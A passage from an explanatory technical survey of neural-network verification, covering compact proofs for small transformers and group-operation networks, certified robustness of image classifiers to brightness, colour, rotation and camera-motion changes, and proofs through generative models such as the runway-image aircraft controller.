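| Multiply some of them, then assume the worst | 7.94 |
| Multiply the largest factor by which each can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Pass worst-case differences through one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the matrices | 2,732 |

In the third method, the four remainders can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. Converting this into a difference between two scores gives 43. The calculation assumes that the vector one matrix stretches most is also the one the next matrix stretches most. These directions mostly don't line up in the actual network, but the verifier has no short proof of that. A limit of 97 would allow errors as large as the difference between tokens 14 apart.

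Proofs that multiplied some of the matrices guaranteed an average accuracy of 67.5%. Those that multiplied none guaranteed 31.6%, and at this network size they needed about as many operations as the ordinary sub-cubic proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, but this would no longer give a guarantee.

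### Networks that learn group operations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to networks that combine two reorderings of five items into one. There are 120 reorderings, so each network has 14,400 possible input pairs. Earlier researchers had proposed two accounts of how such networks work.

Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks are approximately equivariant in each input. In an exactly equivariant version, the right answer would lead by the same margin for every pair, so running the network once would be enough. Since the real networks are only approximately symmetric, the verifier has to allow for the difference:

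1. Use the account and the trained weights to build an idealised network with exact symmetry.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. For each input pair, bound how much of that lead the real network could lose.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

As with the extra margin for roughly symmetric networks, the lead must exceed the possible loss. If the lead is 5 points but a wrong account raises the possible loss from 3 to 9, the verifier no longer counts that pair. Wu and colleagues stress that the verifier must return a valid limit whatever account it receives. If it accepted the account without checking it, a wrong account could produce a wrong accuracy figure.

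Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, though these times exclude the research needed to find the explanation of how the networks compute their answers. The average proved accuracy was 50.4%, but most results were close to either 100% or 0%, and 45 networks had a proved accuracy of at least 95%. By inspecting the weights, they found that 55 networks fitted their explanation, and the average proved accuracy for these was 91.7%.

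In many networks with a limit near zero, some neurons that the account required were missing, or a quantity that should have been constant varied. But a poor limit is not strong evidence that an account is wrong. One of the earlier accounts correctly described a pattern in the neurons of every network, yet a proof based on it guaranteed 0% each time. The account left many details of the weights unspecified, so the verifier had to assume the worst case for them. Wu and colleagues add that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary.

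### Larger networks

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare compact proofs with three other approaches to explaining networks. They consider compact proofs promising because the method tests both an explanation's accuracy and how much it simplifies the network, but they write that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models, where the unexplained noise is greater. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation study.

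The transformer that Gross and colleagues studied also lacks some standard parts of a language model, including the layers that apply activation functions such as ReLU. In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said such non-linear steps seem to be the hardest parts to compress.

One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the network (train it further) so that it fits the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a forthcoming paper on this approach. Fine-tuning could reduce the unexplained errors, but the proof would then apply to the fine-tuned network, not the original.

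## Restricting the check to known image transformations

Image networks are hard to verify partly because every pixel is a separate input. But many changes that matter in practice, such as dimmer light or a tilted camera, alter all the pixels together through a formula with only one or a few parameters. If the verifier treats these parameters as its inputs, the region to check has only a few dimensions, which makes input splitting practical even for large images.

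Restricting the check to a known transformation gives a narrower result than robustness to every small change in the pixels. It can still fully answer a question about the transformation itself, such as whether a network recognises a digit at every angle up to 30 degrees, provided the verifier's description of the transformed images includes all of them.

### One number instead of 784

Suppose we change the brightness of a 28 × 28 image by adding the same number, between −0.1 and 0.1, to all 784 pixels. The resulting images form a line segment between two opposite corners of the box in which each pixel may change by up to 0.1. A uniform brightness change can't produce the other images in the box, because their pixels change by different amounts.

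This matters because networks often respond to differences between pixels. If a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, its value can change by up to 0.2 over the box, but it stays constant along the segment because b cancels.

To check only the segment, the user puts a linear layer in front of the network. Its one input is b, its 784 weights are all 1, and its constants are the original pixel values, so it outputs each pixel plus b. The layer represents the segment exactly, and any ordinary verifier can analyse the combined network. Cutting the range of b into ten pieces gives only ten subproblems.

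Pixel values normally stay between 0 and 1, so a white pixel can't get any brighter. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, express this limit with two ReLUs and include a change in contrast, c. A pixel with the original value x becomes

ReLU((1 + c)x + b) − ReLU((1 + c)x + b − 1)

Because x is fixed, the expression inside each ReLU is linear in b and c.

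The proof covers only this formula over the chosen range, so it doesn't cover, for example, sensor noise on top of a brightness change. To include noise of up to 0.01, the verifier has to let every pixel vary by a further 0.01 in each direction, which brings back a separate, small range for each of the 784 pixels.

### Colour changes and Semantify-NN

Mohapatra and colleagues built Semantify-NN, a tool that adds layers for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness with contrast, and rotation. Hue is a colour's position on the colour wheel. As the hue changes, the red, green and blue values rise, stay level or fall in straight lines, so a layer of ReLUs can reproduce the change exactly.

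One experiment measured how far the hue of CIFAR-10 photos could be turned before verification failed. For one network, giving each pixel its own range and checking the resulting box worked up to an average of 1.7°. The added layer raised this to 21°, and splitting the range of hues raised it to 58°. A search found counterexamples at 87° on average. These tests used one randomly chosen wrong answer per image, so the angles for ruling out every wrong answer could be smaller.

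Two other changes, shifting the image by whole pixels and covering part of it with a square patch, needed no bounds because each produces only finitely many versions of an image. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the network on every version, which took an average of at most 1.4 seconds for any of their networks.

### Why rotation is harder

To compute a rotated image, a program rotates the position of each new pixel backwards to find where it came from in the original. That point usually lies between four original pixels. The most common rule, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of their values. If the point is 0.3 of the way across and 0.6 of the way down, the weights are 0.28 and 0.12 for the upper two pixels and 0.42 and 0.18 for the lower two.

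As the rotation angle changes, the sampled point moves along an arc, and the weights on the four pixels around it change nonlinearly. The formula also changes each time the point crosses into another square of four pixels. A pixel's value therefore follows a curve with kinks, which linear steps and ReLUs can't reproduce exactly. Semantify-NN uses a slightly different averaging rule but has the same problem. On one network for handwritten digits, it could verify an average rotation of only 0.6° without splitting.

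Better bounds can't remove the need to split the set of images and check the parts separately. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on linear bounds shows in one pass that a network gives a set of images the same label, it also shows that the network gives every blend of those images that label. They show two versions of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. If the network correctly classifies the average as an 8, the verifier can't prove in one pass that the network classifies both originals as 3s.

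Good results required about 40,000 pieces, which was too many to verify one by one. Semantify-NN therefore computes each neuron's range on each small piece, merges the ranges, and derives one set of linear bounds from the merged ranges. With 100 pieces inside each half-degree interval, the average verified angle on the digit network rose to 46.2°, close to the 51.4° at which a search found counterexamples. For a CIFAR-10 network, the two angles were further apart, at 14.8° and 37.5°.

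### Fitting two lines to each pixel

In the same year, Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented DeepG, which treats the whole transformation as one function instead of bounding each operation in it. For every pixel, DeepG computes a lower and an upper line that enclose the pixel's value over a range of angles. For one pixel and angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45°), it finds the lower line as follows:

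1. Compute the pixel's value at a few random angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Find the line that stays at or below all these points and is closest to them on average. This is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the first and last points. The true curve may still dip below the line between the points.
3. Calculate how far the curve could dip. Here the limit is 0.10, which includes a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by this amount gives the guaranteed bound 0.97 − 0.90φ.

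The third step makes the method sound by using a Lipschitz constant L, a proven limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change. On an interval of width w, the dip is at most its value at the midpoint plus Lw/2. DeepG applies branch and bound to a single pixel, without the network, repeatedly splitting the interval with the largest possible dip until the result is within the tolerance.

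Because both lines depend on the angle, the verifier retains some of the information that all the pixels rotate together. Balunovic and colleagues compared this with giving each pixel a fixed interval, using the same verifier and the same pieces of the parameter range:

| Images | Transformation | Verified with intervals | Verified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | rotation up to 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
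| MNIST digits | shift up to 2 pixels along each axis | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST digits | rotation up to 5°, scaling and contrast up to 5%, brightness up to 0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | rotation up to 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | rotation up to 2°, shearing up to 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

All ranges run in both directions, and the percentages count only images that the network classifies correctly without any transformation. Balunovic and colleagues trained a separate network for each row, so the rows don't measure how much harder one transformation is than another. The training method also had a large effect. For the two-pixel shift, DeepG verified only 12% of images on a network with standard training. No verifier could have verified more than 48%, because trying 100 random shifts fooled that network on the other 52%.

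### Better bounds or more pieces

A single line fits a sharply bent curve badly. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduce PWL, which uses two lower lines and two upper lines and requires the pixel's value to satisfy all four. On a convolutional network for digits, with rotations of up to 10° checked without splitting the range, PWL raised the share of verified images from 20% to 48%. The gain was smaller when they split the range. On DeepG's 30° rotation test, their single lines verified 90.8% of images and their double lines 92.9%. DeepG had verified 87.8%, and the single lines improved on that mainly because they were used with a stronger verifier.

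Using more pieces can help more than finding better lines, if the lines take little computation. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a program that computes them with much less work than DeepG, which finds each line with a general-purpose solver. The best line always touches at least one of the sampled points, so Super-DeepG calculates the best line through each point and keeps the best of these. In the example above, a lower line through the first point can't have a slope greater than −0.90, or it would pass above the last point. This gives 1.07 − 0.90φ again.

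For the correction, Super-DeepG cuts the range into equal intervals and evaluates them all together instead of splitting the worst one repeatedly. A graphics processor can then handle all pixels and intervals in parallel. Cohen and colleagues compared the two programs on 100 images per test:

| Images and range | Width of each piece | Correct without transformation | Verified | DeepG time per image | Super-DeepG time per image |
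|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48.4 s | 1.14 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel along each axis | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 460.9 s | 1.34 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 72% | 69% | 278.3 s | 0.71 s |

Both programs verified the same share in each of these tests. Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster, but it ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on an ordinary processor, so the new formulas account for only part of the speed-up. In the second row, Super-DeepG sampled 1,000 angles per piece. With ten, it verified the same 86% in 0.13 seconds.

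The first two rows show that narrower pieces help. With pieces of 1°, Super-DeepG verified every digit that the network classified correctly. Cohen and colleagues report a result of 91% for PWL on this task, at 28.3 seconds per image. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because Batten and colleagues describe their test as ten pieces of 3°, which would cover only half of the 60° range.

Narrower pieces can't fully make up for crude bounds. FGV, an earlier tool for graphics processors, uses intervals as bounds instead of lines. On the CIFAR-10 rotation task, it verified 23% of images with a million pieces and still 23% with ten million, which took 443 seconds per image. Super-DeepG verified 65% in 1.9 seconds, using 20 pieces with ten sampled angles each. FGV did much better on networks trained specifically for it. On one such network for digits, it matched Super-DeepG's 94% and was about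 85 times as fast.

Super-DeepG can also handle somewhat larger images. Cohen and colleagues tested it on TinyImageNet, a dataset of photos in 200 classes, using a network from the 2024 verification competition that had no special training for rotation. The network classified 59% of the test images correctly. Super-DeepG verified 18% for rotations of up to 5° in either direction, 36% for scaling of up to 2%, and 48% for shearing of up to 2%, in 3 to 5 seconds per image.

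### Combining transformations

Separate proofs for rotation and scaling don't cover an image that is both rotated and scaled. To cover such images, the verifier has to check both transformations together, with one parameter for each. The combined proof also covers each transformation alone, as long as the other parameter's range includes "no change".

As with input splitting, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In the fast digit test, Super-DeepG's correction step cut each piece into about 250 intervals. With that many intervals for every parameter, each pixel would need about 62,500 cells for two parameters and 15.6 million for three. The number of verifier calls also multiplies. If rotation needs 60 pieces and scaling needs 10, combining them needs 600.

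An alternative method applies Lipschitz optimisation directly to the network's output as a function of the transformation parameters, without computing bounds for each pixel. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) uses this method to compare large ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, shifting and scaling. Its guarantee requires a correct limit on how fast the network's output can change, which is much harder to prove than a limit for one pixel.

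### Camera motion

Rotating a picture in its plane reproduces only one of the ways a camera can turn. When a camera turns sideways, parts of the image also stretch by different amounts. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended PWL to these perspective effects. A homography is the mapping between two views of the same flat surface.

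For yaw, a sideways turn by an angle ψ, the formula involves the camera's focal length f, measured in pixels. A pixel at horizontal distance a from the centre of the new image comes from this distance in the original:

f · (f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

With f = 100 and a turn of 5°, the centre pixel comes from a point 8.7 pixels away. A pixel 50 to the right of the centre comes from a point 11.4 pixels further right, so a uniform shift can't reproduce the change.

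The denominator reaches zero at some angle, and the Lipschitz constant grows without bound near it. In Durand and colleagues' tests, this happened only at 72° or more, far outside the ranges they checked. They derived similar formulas for rotating the camera about the other two axes and for moving it along all three.

They tested their program against PWL on ordinary rotations, since PWL can't handle perspective. In their abstract, they report that it was up to 89% faster and gave up to 7% tighter bounds, but these figures come from different tests. For rotations of 5° on CIFAR-10, it computed an image's bounds in 99 seconds, compared with 910 for PWL, but the bounds were only 1% tighter. For 20°, the bounds were 7% tighter and the time fell by 40%.

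Durand and colleagues then verified networks from the verification competition on 100 images per dataset. GTSRB consists of photos of German traffic signs.

| Camera motion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
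| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll is the same as rotating the image, and under the paper's assumptions, moving sideways is the same as shearing it. Networks are often trained on rotated and sheared images, which may explain the higher rates. On traffic signs, 178 runs timed out and none produced a proof.

For MNIST, the verified share was 76% for yaw of up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and zero for up to 10°. Part of this decline probably comes from over-approximation error, because the lines fit a longer curve less well. A low share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network fails. Durand and colleagues name input splitting as the usual remedy for this error.

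They also trained a small classifier to detect whether a runway is visible in a 32 × 32 pixel image. They could verify the classifier on only 16% of test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres, and on 1% for turns of 1°.

The soundness of all these bounds depends on the Lipschitz constant. Durand and colleagues list a correction for a term that was missing from this constant in the PWL code. Without that term, the constant could be too small, and a line might not move far enough to enclose the curve. Super-DeepG takes its calculation of the constant from PWL, so it is worth checking for the same omission.

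### What the formulas leave out

The camera-motion formulas assume a known lens and a flat scene where no object hides another. In a real scene, nearby objects shift more than distant ones when the camera moves, and hidden objects can come into view. A proof based on one flat picture doesn't cover the resulting images. But if the camera turns without changing position, the formula is correct for a scene of any shape, except for what enters at the edges.

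The simplified formulas for movement also assume a level camera above a horizontal surface, which suits a runway or road markings. A traffic sign stands upright, so its image changes differently as the camera moves towards it, and the general formula would have to use the plane of the sign.

Even for a flat scene, when a camera turns, new parts of the scene enter at one edge, and the program has to fill them in because the original photo didn't show them. Durand and colleagues filled these areas with black in their main tests. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, they verified 34% of images with black filling and 42% when they mirrored the image at its edge. Both proofs are valid for the images the program computes, but a real camera would record something different in the filled areas.

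Interpolation is similarly limited because it computes new pixels by averaging old ones, so it can blur fine detail but can't add any. A real camera that turns slightly records the scene again and may pick up a thin line that fell between two pixels before. The proof also depends on the interpolation rule, so a proof for bilinear interpolation doesn't automatically cover another rule, such as Semantify-NN's.

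### Objects that move separately

All the transformations so far apply to the whole image, but objects in a scene can move independently. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) covers this case for networks that control a simulated machine from images. One example is Acrobot, a pair of linked arms. The first arm turns about a fixed point and the second turns about the end of the first, so the second arm's image both rotates and shifts.

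Their method computes the states that the machine could be in after one time step:

1. Give each object its own picture and a mask that marks which pixels it occupies.
2. Use DeepG to bound every pixel of each picture and mask over the current range of positions.
3. Combine the objects into one image. A pixel with mask value m has the value m × object + (1 − m) × background. Both the mask and the object's colour are uncertain, so the verifier also has to bound their product.
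4. Compute bounds on the controller's action, and from these bounds on the machine's next state.

Repeating the procedure from the new range of states covers further steps. The original uncertainty consists of a few angles and positions, while a 100 × 100 pixel colour image has 30,000 values.

Estornell and colleagues tested the method on Acrobot, a pendulum, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. Bounding a 100 × 100 pixel image took 26.2 seconds for Acrobot, 17.3 for CartPole and 4.3 for the pendulum. Bounding a 10 × 10 pixel image took between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds, so the time grew more slowly than the number of pixels.

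The results are sets of reachable states rather than a share of verified cases. The sets were still informative after several steps, but they became looser over time, especially for Acrobot's second arm. They were also looser with larger images. Each image size had its own controller, so either the images or the controllers' behavior could be the cause.

The method requires a model of the machine's motion and a scene that separates cleanly into objects with known movements. These are available in a simulator, but a proof about simulated images doesn't apply to real camera images without evidence that the two match. For changes with no simple formula, such as different weather, a verifier needs a learned generator or a detailed model of the scene.

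## Restricting the check to learned image models, features and concepts

No simple formula describes how a runway looks in the rain or how a face changes as its eyes open, so researchers model such changes with a generator, a network trained to turn a few numbers, called latent variables, into an image. A verifier can then check an image network over ranges of these variables instead of ranges of pixel values. The resulting proof covers only images that the generator produces. It extends to real images only under a further condition, which the studies below measure but do not prove.

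### What a proof through a generator covers

Let N be the network to verify and G the generator. Feeding G's output into N gives one combined network, N(G(z)), whose inputs are the latent variables z. For a chosen range Z of latent variables, the verifier proves that

N(G(z)) is safe for every z in Z.

This is an ordinary verification problem with few inputs, so input splitting is practical. The drawback is that the network is deeper, since the verifier has to bound the layers of G as well as those of N.

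A conclusion about a set X of real images also needs a coverage premise: for every x in X, some z in Z gives G(z) = x. A generator almost never reproduces a photograph exactly, so a more realistic premise is that every x in X lies within a distance r of some generated image. The verifier then has to prove a stronger statement:

N(G(z) + e) is safe for every z in Z and every change e of size at most r.

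For example, suppose that images have two pixels, the generator is G(z) = (z, 1 − z) for z between 0 and 1, and the network N adds the two pixels. The property to prove is that the sum is at most 1.2. Every generated image has a sum of exactly 1, so the proof through the generator succeeds. But the image (0.9, 0.9), which G can't produce, has a sum of 1.8. If every real image lies within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 of a generated one, its sum is at most 1 + √2 × 0.1 ≈ 1.14, so the property holds for real images too.

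A generator can also produce images that no camera would record. These can make a true property harder to prove or cause false alarms, but they don't make the proof unsound. Real images that the generator can't produce are the more serious problem, because the proof doesn't apply to them.

VNN-COMP, the verification competition, has a benchmark of this type called cGAN. Its generators produce an image of a road scene from five inputs. One sets the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the other four are noise inputs that determine the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property to verify is that this estimate stays close to the input distance. The property concerns only generated images, so it does not require the premise that the generator covers real ones.

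### Steering an aircraft from runway images

The most complete example is *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), which verifies a network used to steer a taxiing aircraft with a camera on its right wing. Software first reduces each camera image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The network uses these 128 numbers to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

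The dataset contains 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from the same 200-metre stretch of runway. The aircraft was up to 11 metres to either side of the centre line, with a heading error of up to 30 degrees. The generator takes the aircraft's position across the runway, p, its heading error, θ, and two latent variables between −1 and 1. The latent variables represent what p and θ don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

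They first trained a convolutional generator and then a plain ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. Most verifiers need a network of this simpler kind. The verification has four steps:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce for any state in the cell and any values of the latent variables. This step uses zonotope bounds and input splitting.
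3. From these limits and the equations of motion, find every cell that the aircraft could reach one time step later.
4. Follow these links from cell to cell to find which states the aircraft could eventually reach.

Without the generator, splitting each pixel's range in half once would give 2¹²⁸ boxes, and it would be unclear which of them contain runway images.

The first property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 metres from the centre line. Katz and colleagues proved this for starting positions across the full width of the runway, as long as the heading error is fairly small. The result was inconclusive for states where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. The second property was that the controller guides the aircraft towards the centre. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10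 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. In some of these starting states the aircraft is at the edge and pointing outwards, so the second result doesn't imply that it stays on the runway throughout.

In an early run, the generator often drew faulty images when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1, so Katz and colleagues limited both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, which keeps 64% of the original latent space. This narrows the claim further, because it no longer covers real images that the generator could match only in the discarded part, although they report that the cut hardly changed their measure of coverage.

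### Measuring coverage

That measure is called recall. For each training image, Katz and colleagues found the closest image that the generator can produce for the same p and θ. Recall is the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. The state must be fixed because otherwise a generator that drew perfect runway pictures but assigned them to the wrong positions would have full recall, even though the proof would model the aircraft as reacting to the wrong picture at each position.

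The researchers used recall to compare two ways of training the simplified generator. One version was trained to copy the outputs of the convolutional generator. The other was trained to fool a second network that tells real images from generated ones, and almost all its images showed views between two dashes of the centre line, a failure known as mode collapse. Recall revealed this failure because many training images with a visible dash had no close match among the generated ones. For the copying version, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

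The distances are Euclidean, so changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1, as does changing all 128 pixels by about 0.09 each. To a person, the second change might look like slightly different lighting, but it could have a large effect on the network. The published proof covers only the generated images. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work, so even a perfect recall score at a distance of, say, 0.5 would not extend the proof to the training images.

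The argument for using a generator anyway is that the usual alternative, a proof about small changes to each pixel, is less relevant. It covers sensor noise but not skid marks or changes in the light, which the aircraft will encounter. A user can also easily set limits on p and θ, whereas nobody can write down limits on 128 pixels that include every picture of a runway and exclude everything else. The objection is that this only moves the difficulty from stating the property to justifying the premise that the generator covers the right images. The definition of a pixel ball fixes which images it contains, but the images a generator covers depend on its training, and the user has to find out by testing.

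Testing can at least give a statistical guarantee. Showing that a single image is covered is easy, because it takes only one z with G(z) within r of the image, and an ordinary search can look for one. If this succeeds for all n new images drawn at random from the system's operating conditions, then with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of such images are not covered. For 3,000 images, this is about 0.1%.

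This guarantee holds only if the test images were not used to train the generator. Katz and colleagues computed their recall scores on training images, which probably makes coverage look better than it is. The guarantee also applies only to the conditions sampled, which here would mean one stretch of one runway in a simulator. Finally, the proof that the aircraft stays on the runway requires every image on a trip to be covered, but if 0.1% of images are not covered, a trip with 1,000 images contains one of them on average.

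### Learning changes from pairs of images

Katz and colleagues generate images from scratch. A generator can also take an existing image and alter it, which suits questions of local robustness. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train such a generator on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a changed version, such as the same room under two different lights. For an original image x, the learned perturbation set is

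S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

It contains every image that the generator g can make from x with a latent vector z no longer than ε. The definition is precise, so a verifier or an attacker can work with it, but the set may not contain the real changes. Wong and Kolter therefore propose two criteria:

- The necessary subset criterion requires S(x) to contain an image within a distance δ of the real changed version. This is the coverage premise for one pair of images.
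- The sufficient likelihood criterion requires the real changed version to have a high enough probability when z is drawn at random. This matters for training on random variations, which should look like the real ones.

For verification, the generator only needs to be able to produce each real change from some allowed z. The change is then covered even if it is very unlikely under the generator.

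Wong and Kolter prove that the conditional variational autoencoder meets both criteria if training goes well. During training, an extra network called the encoder takes both images of a pair and outputs a probability distribution over the latent vectors that could turn one into the other. Suppose the squared error of the generated image, averaged over this distribution, is 0.04, and a ball of latent vectors holds 80% of the probability. If every error inside the ball were above 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, the average would exceed 0.04. So at least one latent vector in the ball gives an error of 0.05 or less.

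The ball in this argument is centred on the encoder's proposal, which depends on the changed image, but the perturbation set has to be defined without that image. A second part of the proof therefore uses the training objective, which keeps the encoder's distribution close to a standard distribution that depends only on the original image. The closer the two distributions are, the smaller the ε needed for the set to include the good latent vector.

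If the training loss on a pair is low, the theorem gives a guarantee for that pair. It doesn't guarantee a low loss on uncollected pairs, so coverage of new images again has to be measured. Wong and Kolter also note that autoencoders of this type may be unable to reach the limit at which the error disappears.

They measured both criteria on three datasets. The first column of numbers gives the error of the best image in the set, and the second gives the average error of a random one:

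| Changes learned | Best match | Random sample | Encoder's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, shifting and skewing digits | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Common corruptions of CIFAR-10 photos | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| Lighting of indoor scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.004 |

The best match was always worse than the encoder's own reconstruction, because limiting the length of z leaves out some useful latent vectors. A larger ε would improve the match but would also add images to the set, including unrealistic ones. For the digits, a formula gives the true set of changes, so Wong and Kolter could compare the learned set with the true one. A learned set is useful for the other two datasets because no such formula exists for them.

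### Moving along one direction in latent space

A user may want to verify one specific change, such as opening the eyes in a portrait, with everything else held constant. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, present a framework called GCert for this purpose. It first finds a latent point z whose image matches the original. It then moves along a direction s that stands for the change, and the verifier checks every image

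G(z + t·s) for t between 0 and the largest allowed change.

In an ordinary generator, moving along such a line can change several things at once. Yuan and colleagues give examples from an earlier method, GenProve, which follows the line between the latent points of two given images. The person's gender may change along the line between two views of a face from different angles, and the line between a picture and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may include a copy rotated by 90 degrees.

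GCert therefore requires independence and continuity. Independence means that moving along one latent direction changes only one aspect of the image. To find such directions, GCert computes how each pixel responds to each latent variable near z, removes the part that looks like noise, and splits the rest into perpendicular directions. Continuity means that, for some constant C, the distance between any two generated images is between 1/C and C times the distance between their latent points. This rules out sudden jumps and prevents two different latent points from giving the same image. GCert encourages continuity by adding a penalty when it trains the generator.

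Checking only a line takes much less computation. Along a straight line, the value z of a ReLU neuron is a linear function of t, so it crosses zero at most once. A layer of N neurons can therefore cut the line into at most N + 1 straight pieces, and the next layer can cut each of those into at most N + 1. Two layers of 100 neurons give at most 10,201 pieces, compared with up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons in general. The verifier can follow every piece exactly and calculate the share of the line on which the network's answer stays the same. Following the pieces exactly requires a generator made only of linear steps and ReLUs, so Yuan and colleagues use two ReLUs in place of the curved function that usually keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

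They argue that continuity also makes the check sound for the intended change, because leaving out a changed image would require two latent points to produce the same image. This doesn't follow. A straight line and an arc can both be continuous, never cross themselves, and join the same two points, yet have no other points in common. Similarly, a generator could move smoothly from an upright digit to one rotated by 30 degrees through images that are not exact rotations. The proof then covers the generator's version of the rotation, which is a narrowed claim.

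For shifts, rotations, scaling and shearing, Yuan and colleagues sampled points on the line between two images and measured the box around the digit. In all 10,000 checks per setting, the intermediate image differed from the end images by no more than the end images differed from each other. This suggests that the line contains few unwanted images, but it doesn't show that the line contains all the wanted ones. The tests also cover only a sample of points, so they don't prove that the trained generator is continuous in the required sense.

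Yuan and colleagues say that GCert can't certify changes that are missing from the generator's training data. If all the training faces have closed eyes, a proof about that generator doesn't protect against an attacker who uses faces with open eyes. Their remedy is to retrain the generator with the missing images.

### Bounding every view of a reconstructed scene

A more recent approach replaces the latent variables with the position and direction of a camera. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a Gaussian splat, a three-dimensional model of a scene that is reconstructed from photographs and made of up to several hundred thousand soft-edged coloured blobs. Its program, AbstractSplat, takes a range of camera positions and angles and computes lower and upper limits for the colour of every pixel, which are guaranteed to hold for every view in the range.

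The program follows the same steps as ordinary rendering software, but computes linear bounds instead of single numbers. It moves the blobs into the camera's coordinates, projects them onto the image, works out how strongly each blob covers each pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. Two of these steps needed new methods.

How strongly a blob covers a pixel depends on the inverse of a matrix that describes the blob's shape. Standard formulas for the inverse involve a division, and the bounds become very loose when the divisor can be close to zero. AbstractSplat instead approximates the inverse with a sum of products and bounds the error. In one example, this reduced the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.66 found by sampling.

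Blending normally requires sorting the blobs by depth. If the camera can move, several blobs might be in front, and counting all of them as the front one can wrongly allow the pixel to turn white. AbstractSplat avoids sorting by comparing blobs in pairs and dimming each blob's colour for every other blob that could be in front of it. In an example with three blobs, the upper limit on a pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

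The bounds on full scenes are much looser. The table compares the average width of a pixel's colour range with the width found by drawing random views. The largest possible width is √3 ≈ 1.73, the distance from black to white:

| Scene and camera range | Parts | Time | Average width | Width from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees, shift of up to 10 units | 100 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Pine trees, same range | 200 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
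| Toy bulldozer, turn of up to 0.3 radians | 60 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Garden, shift of up to 0.05 units | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump, shift of up to 0.002 units | 1 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

These images have between 72 × 72 and 200 × 200 pixels. Splitting the camera range into more parts tightens the bounds, as input splitting does for a network. But in every row except the last, the bounds allow at least one pixel to have any colour. Li and colleagues also compared AbstractSplat with an earlier program for scenes made of triangles. AbstractSplat was up to about 14 times faster and could handle camera rotation, but its average bounds were looser for larger shifts.

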